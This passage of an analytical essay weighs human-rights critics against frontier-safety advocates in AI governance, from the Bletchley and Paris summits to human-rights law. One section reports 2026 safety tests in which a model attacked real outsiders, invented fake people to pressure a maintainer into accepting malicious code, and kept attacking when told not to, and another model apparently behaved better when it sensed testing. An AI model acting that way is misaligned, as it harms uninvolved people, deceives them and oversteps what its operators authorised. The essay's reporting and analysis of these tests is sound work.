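They argued that a society without the "institutions, laws, powers, and accountability" to deal with today's problems would be unprepared for tomorrow's. This is plausible for general powers, because a regulator that can already demand a company's records, order an independent test and fine the company will not have to acquire those powers during an emergency. It is less convincing for specialised work. Learning to audit hiring software does not teach a labour inspector to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Clifford told MPs that such tests need knowledge of threats that only national-security agencies have. Still, the argument appealed to people on both sides, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the communiqué alongside the Algorithmic Justice League.

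The signatories, who attended the summit, acknowledged that they were only a "limited few" and could not speak for the communities affected by AI, especially those outside rich countries. In that respect they supported the open letter's complaint.

### The government's defence and the Bletchley Declaration

Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told MPs a week after the summit that the conflict between present-day and existential risks had been "massively oversold". He said that the civil-society guests did not all belong to one camp, and that AI companies also worked on bias. Clifford rejected reports that the organisers had excluded the subject. He said one roundtable dealt with bias and social harms, and opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed working class.

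The agenda partly supports him. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan, then the technology secretary, listed the integration of AI into society as one of four themes for the first morning and said that some risks were already harming people. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency as frontier risks, and that several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The critics were therefore right that the summit gave present harms a lower priority, as the organisers had announced in advance, but wrong if they meant that it ignored those harms.

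The government's best argument was that other bodies were already dealing with those harms. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that officials justified the narrow scope this way, and judges the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance. Camrose gave a domestic version of the argument in his reply to O'Grady, citing the Equality Act, the Human Rights Act and employment tribunals. This is close to Solomon's view that existing rights already apply to AI. But the argument depends on how well the other bodies deal with the harms. The G7 and the OECD had produced voluntary codes and principles, and Access Now later found the Council of Europe's treaty full of exemptions.

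Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the summit's main text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they recognise that the protection of human rights, fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection "needs to be addressed", and they call these matters "critically important". They acknowledge that AI already poses significant risks in areas such as housing, employment and justice, and also warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

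On frontier risks, the governments then set out a joint agenda of scientific research, testing and "risk-based policies" (the approach that Access Now had opposed in the EU), while on human rights they welcome work that others are doing. The Declaration does not mention police surveillance or remedies for victims, and Clifford confirmed to MPs that it created no formal obligations. That made it easier for governments with very different human-rights records to endorse the same paragraph.

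### Access Now's attack on effective altruism

Access Now published its harshest criticism almost a year later, in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*. Its *UN General Assembly* page dates the post to 24 September 2024, two months after Solomon left, so the post is not evidence of his views.

In it, Access Now describes the growing influence of people and organisations aligned with effective altruism as "a more complex threat" to human-rights-based governance than exemptions and lobbying. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and some have concluded that preventing human extinction should come first. Access Now makes several charges against them, some stronger than others.

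The criticism of the movement's money and influence has the most support. Access Now calls the movement "billionaire-backed" and says that anyone in AI policy will have noticed the new advocacy groups, often with "future" in their names. Its post names no group or sum, but *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from a co-founder of Facebook, and the organisation was also on the Bletchley guest list. This establishes that the network had access to policymakers, but not that the fellows changed any law or that their arguments were bad. Access Now has corporate backers too. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sponsored RightsCon in 2023.

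Access Now adds that some organisations "at the fringes" have links to racist and eugenicist philosophies. It does not name them, so readers cannot tell how many there are or how close the links are. Even if true, the charge would not apply to the more moderate groups, which Access Now treats separately.

Its philosophical objection to those groups is that they take a "radically utilitarian" approach that is "fundamentally misaligned with human rights". Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's welfare. If a policy reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average among the 8 billion people alive, and someone who also counted a trillion future people would value it at about a million lives. By this arithmetic, the policy could seem acceptable even if it were certain to do an injustice to a few thousand people. Human-rights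 law exists partly to forbid such trade-offs; for example, a government may not torture a prisoner even if the expected benefits to others are large.

The conflict is real, but it does not extend to everyone who worries about catastrophe. Extinction would violate every living person's right to life, and human-rights treaties oblige governments to protect life as well as refrain from taking it. Sunak justified the summit by the state's duty to keep people safe, which does not depend on a theory about future generations. Access Now would have to show that particular policies sacrifice people's rights for a greater total good, and the post gives no example.

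Access Now also claims that the catastrophic-risk agenda distracts the public and drains "regulatory energy" from present harms, but its post doesn't support this causal claim with any comparison of attention or legislation before and after the agenda took hold. Its complaints about the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty point to other causes: exemptions and industry lobbying. Access Now supports these complaints much better than its claims about effective altruism, citing specific provisions and quoting another organisation that followed the treaty negotiations.

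The boldest claim is that regulators are wasting their effort on "science fiction risks that will never materialize". In 2023, Access Now had denied that AI systems at the time could seize power, and had signed a letter that described existential risks as remote but mentioned managing future ones. Now it ruled them out forever without giving a reason. Its argument did not require this, because someone who thinks a catastrophe merely unlikely can still argue that governments should deal with wrongful arrests first. Donelan had shown the opposite attitude in opening the Bletchley summit, when she quoted the codebreaker and mathematician I. J. Good as saying that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

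Some of Access Now's allies have engaged more with the opposing case. AlgorithmWatch, a partner whose work Access Now recommends in its explainer, sets out that case in a later position paper before criticising it. Proponents claim that the effective cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, and that AI as capable as a human mind could then be used to improve AI further. A critic can dispute either of these steps more easily than a label such as "science fiction".

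### The Paris summit of February 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, disappointed both sides. France had dropped "safety" from the title and used the event to attract investment. About 60 countries signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation would stifle innovation.

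Access Now's *AI Action Summit* calls the event "a missed opportunity" for AI governance centred on human rights. Access Now attended this time, but complained that the organisers had invited few civil-society groups, especially from the Global Majority, and had given the stage to technology companies. It praised the declaration's intentions and welcomed Current AI, a new fund for AI in the public interest. But it found no concrete action on human rights, and it dismissed a new coalition on AI's environmental costs as non-binding and unfunded.

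Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called the summit a "missed opportunity", as Davies reports in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. He wanted more urgency about the risks of highly capable AI, the economic upheaval it might cause and "the need for democracies to keep the lead". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, thought the declaration too weak on security threats. Access Now would presumably have welcomed more discussion of the economic effects. But keeping democracies in the lead would in practice favour the American companies and governments whose dominance it objects to, and it thought speakers like Amodei were given too much prominence.

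A few rights groups used the occasion to present their own concerns as matters of safety. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that had signed the 2023 letter, asked governments in *AI Summit* to prioritise "AI safety, grounded in human rights". In Paris, however, the organisers had moved away from the frontier focus that Access Now and its allies had criticised at Bletchley, and they gave the time to investment and innovation. Human rights gained little from the change, which counts against the view that fear of extinction is the main thing keeping them off the agenda.

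## The frontier-safety reply and the points on which the two positions part

### The case for acting early

Critics soon complained that the researchers who signed the extinction statement of May 2023 were distracting people from harms AI was already causing. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures as volunteers, replied in August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They pointed out that most signatories were academics who did not work for the industry. They argue that present harms and extinction have common causes, and that treating them as competing concerns makes both harder to prevent.

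One cause is that engineers do not know how to build AI systems that "reliably behave exactly as we intend them to". Brauner and Chan give the example of software that was supposed to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated their needs. Brauner and Chan think that if far more capable systems with the same kind of fault came to run factories and armies, people could lose control of their future or die out. The other cause is competition between organisations that answer to almost nobody. Microsoft rushed out a chatbot that threatened its users. The Dutch tax authority, in a scandal separate from SyRI, replaced human judgement with risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

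Supporters of the frontier-safety framing also argue that the rules have to be in place before a disaster happens. Regulators usually learn from accidents, as when investigators find out why an aircraft crashed and the rules change. Nobody could learn from an extinction, and some smaller disasters would also be irreversible. Brauner and Chan cite Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI will broadly surpass human abilities within five to 20 years, and they call even 20 years "little time to create the complex global governance structures" that the technology needs. They compare AI to the climate, where governments deal with air pollution and floods now while trying to prevent worse harm later.

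By 2026 government testers were making a similar case from their own experience. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Sunak had announced as the AI Safety Institute, found that models it was testing had acted against members of the public. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, calls for such behaviour to be understood and addressed "before more capable models are widely deployed".

The argument from common causes works better for some harms than others. More reliable software would have helped the Black patients, but not a journalist with spyware on her phone, because spyware harms people when it works as intended. Weak accountability is a better candidate for a common cause, since it lets a police force misuse a working system and a developer release an unsafe one. Brauner and Chan accept that the work on present harms and the work on extinction sometimes differ.

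### How speculative the risks are

In 2023 Access Now denied that existing systems could seize power, and in 2024 it dismissed such risks as "science fiction". Many others took a similar view. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public discussion of risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" and a *Washington Post* piece that called the risk "purely hypothetical". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) took a milder position. It accepted that superintelligent systems could be extremely dangerous, but argued that researchers and policymakers should first spend most of their time on urgent harms, reasoning that progress had slowed and that there was "plenty of time".

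Nobody can observe an extinction in advance, so the evidence has to come from the steps that might lead to one. Two sets of tests by the AI Security Institute in 2026 bear on what models do without being told to and what they can do.

In July the institute ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times across seven models. To see the most the models could do, staff gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), an analysis by the model's developer, Anthropic. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, invented several people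 to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The AI Security Institute's own mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, and the instructions did not forbid action on the open internet. The model's reasoning also described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, so it may have misread its situation. The institute's October post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up study of that possibility.

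In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation, adding more and more information that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly when they asked whether an attack would harm somebody real. Yet when they let it resume the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 such additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would cause harm, although for some the finding depended on how the researchers worded the question. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it did better partly because it more often recognised that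 it was being tested. If so, its good conduct is weaker evidence of how it would act outside tests.

The second set of tests measured capability. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, and no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The developers' safeguards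 were also off, so the public version would not necessarily do as well.

These results make the Brookings forecast out of date, and "science fiction" is now a poor description of the earlier steps in the argument about loss of control. Models have deceived people in pursuit of a goal, gone beyond what their operators authorised, and found their own way into a hardened network. Misuse is a more direct danger, because a criminal who obtained such a model without its safeguards could do harm without the model escaping anyone's control. Access Now was probably right about the much weaker systems of 2023 but wrong to rule out these dangers in all later ones.

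The tests do not show how likely extinction is. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, not to gain power, and none of the models tried to break out of the environment that separated them from the institute's other systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of raising the alarm. To threaten humanity, an AI system would have to act on a far larger scale and keep going while people tried to stop it, and no experiment has measured how likely that is.

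AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, cites one estimate of a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Müller and Spielkamp object that such figures are personal judgements about something unprecedented, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin flip by repeated trials. This is a good reason to distrust the 5% figure, but not to assume that the risk is zero. *Big bang, low bar* defends the usual rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That rule is enough to justify testing models, but it does not determine how much money a government should take from other problems.

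### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The best-known evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, all participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

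The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised that concern slightly. In one result from the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce the drop, and every group in it thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

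This is good evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make the public forget about bias. But the study did not test the claim that matters most to Access Now, which is about regulators. A participant could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a minister with room for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Participants also saw a handful of headlines once, whereas officials have heard the warnings for years. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

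The evidence on policymakers is mostly circumstantial. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies promoted the fear of extinction to make documented harms look small. He notes that American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning, praised America's voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but companies had been lobbying against the Act anyway, and she might have wanted weaker rules to help European industry. Kayser-Bril also has no direct evidence of the executives' motives, and even if he is right about them, most of the signatories had nothing to sell.

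A more concrete case is the UK's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed its concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

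Ministers denied that much had changed. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the staff had "always focused on" and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, including through its Fairness Innovation Challenge (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But the remit did narrow, since the government had named bias and misinformation among the risks to be explored when it launched the institute in November 2023. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists later studies of fraud, voters' use of chatbots and productivity at work, but none of the titles mentions bias. The institute still studies some present harms, chiefly where they overlap with crime or politics.

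Funding also appears to have favoured alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, over work on bias. By February 2026 an international coalition led by the institute had raised £27 million for alignment research, whereas the Fairness Innovation Challenge had offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the £27 million includes contributions from companies and charities, and other British regulators also deal with discrimination. Still, it suggests that less was being done about bias elsewhere than the assurance had implied. But Kyle justified the change on grounds of national security and economic growth and removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, so it is hard to attribute the change to fear of extinction.

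### Whether human-rights law can cover catastrophe

If human-rights law already requires governments to guard against catastrophic risks, Access Now could accept much of the frontier-safety programme while keeping human rights as its starting point. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interpreted the article as requiring states to take reasonable steps against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies, provided the steps do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. The Committee names climate change among the most serious threats to the right to life of present and future generations, so the duty extends beyond familiar dangers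 and people already born.

The AI Security Institute's work makes this duty harder for the British government to avoid. Once the government's own testers have reported that a model can break into a hardened network, a minister could not easily call a fatal AI cyberattack on a hospital unforeseeable. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act on an expert warning. Experts had told the authorities about the methane at a rubbish tip in Istanbul two years before it exploded and killed 39 people.

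In that case, people had died and the way methane explodes was well understood. A claimant seeking protection from a future AI system could point to neither past deaths nor a well-understood mechanism. The closest comparison is the case of Ioane Teitiota, who argued that New Zealand should not deport him to Kiribati because the rising sea would make the islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. In a decision published in 2020, the Human Rights Committee accepted that climate change could threaten the right to life, but it rejected his claim, partly because governments still had time to protect the islanders. His claim failed even though climate scientists agree about climate change far more than AI researchers agree about the risk of extinction.

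The claimant would also usually have to sue a government for failing to regulate a company. This is harder than the SyRI case, in which the government ran the system and had to justify it. Individuals cannot bring an international complaint under the covenant against the countries where most frontier developers are based, because China has not ratified it and the United States has not accepted the complaints procedure.

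Remedy is a further problem because courts mostly act after somebody has suffered a violation. They can stop a programme, as in the Netherlands, or order compensation, but no court could compensate the victims of an extinction, and a company responsible for an engineered pandemic could pay for only a fraction of the loss. Human-rights law can require a government to prevent such things, but it does not specify which models to test or what result should stop a release. Legislators would have to write those rules, with help from the specialists whom Access Now suspects of draining regulators' energy.

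General Comment 36 also counts against the claim that frontier safety depends on utilitarian ethics, since it reaches a duty of precaution without adding up people's welfare. Müller and Spielkamp share Access Now's objection to letting the number of future people outweigh the rights of people alive today. This is a fair criticism of the strongest form of longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. But Brauner and Chan do not mention distant generations, and the AI Security Institute's case concerns dangers to living people.

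The choice of ethics matters once preventing a disaster infringes somebody's rights. Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor large uses of computing power and their purposes. As long as only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, this would hardly affect anyone's privacy. If training became so cheap that the authorities had to monitor ordinary people's computers, a utilitarian might still accept the surveillance to avert a large enough disaster. But a human-rights court would ask whether it was proportionate and could forbid it.

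### What both sides could support

AlgorithmWatch comes closest to combining the two positions. Müller and Spielkamp take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, but they reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with human-like ability across most subjects. They object above all to treating AGI as inevitable, because this leaves citizens to discuss how to make it safe when they might prefer to decide what kinds of AI to build. They also suggest that human-rights violations could erode democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against any existential threat. They call this route to collapse about as plausible as a misaligned AI but offer no evidence, a weakness they criticise in others.

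They go too far in claiming that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate, since groups from both camps signed the same communiqué at Bletchley. Their own programme includes assessments of AI's impact on fundamental rights, studies of chatbots during elections, and investigations of data centres and working conditions, but none of these would have revealed how Mythos 5 behaved in July 2026. The institute's test did reveal it, but also exposed people who had never agreed to take part, and the *Incident Report* concedes that in several cases only human vigilance stopped Mythos 5. A digital-rights group could have told the institute to think about those people first.

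Independent auditing is the most obvious demand the two sides share. Brauner and Chan want outside auditors to examine AI companies and want national agencies to enforce safety standards, and the civil-society guests at Bletchley asked for independent testing backed by penalties. One law could give inspectors access to both a hiring tool and a frontier model, although each would need different specialists. Both sides could also support mandatory incident reporting. The institute published its account a week after discovering the problem and contacted people its models had targeted. A law could require companies to do the same, which would give safety researchers data and affected communities a chance to seek redress.

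The two positions partly overlap on weapons. Brauner and Chan want governments to avoid lethal autonomous weapons and keep meaningful human control of critical decisions, while Access Now joined a call for the military to stop using AI anywhere in the process of finding and attacking targets. Brauner and Chan might accept an air force using a computer to suggest targets if officers approved each one, but Access Now would not.

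Brauner and Chan also ask for much more public funding for research outside the companies, on AI safety and AI's effects on society. AlgorithmWatch would welcome independent research, but it thinks work on existential risk already takes too much of the funding. The two sides would probably agree to create a public fund but disagree about how to divide it.
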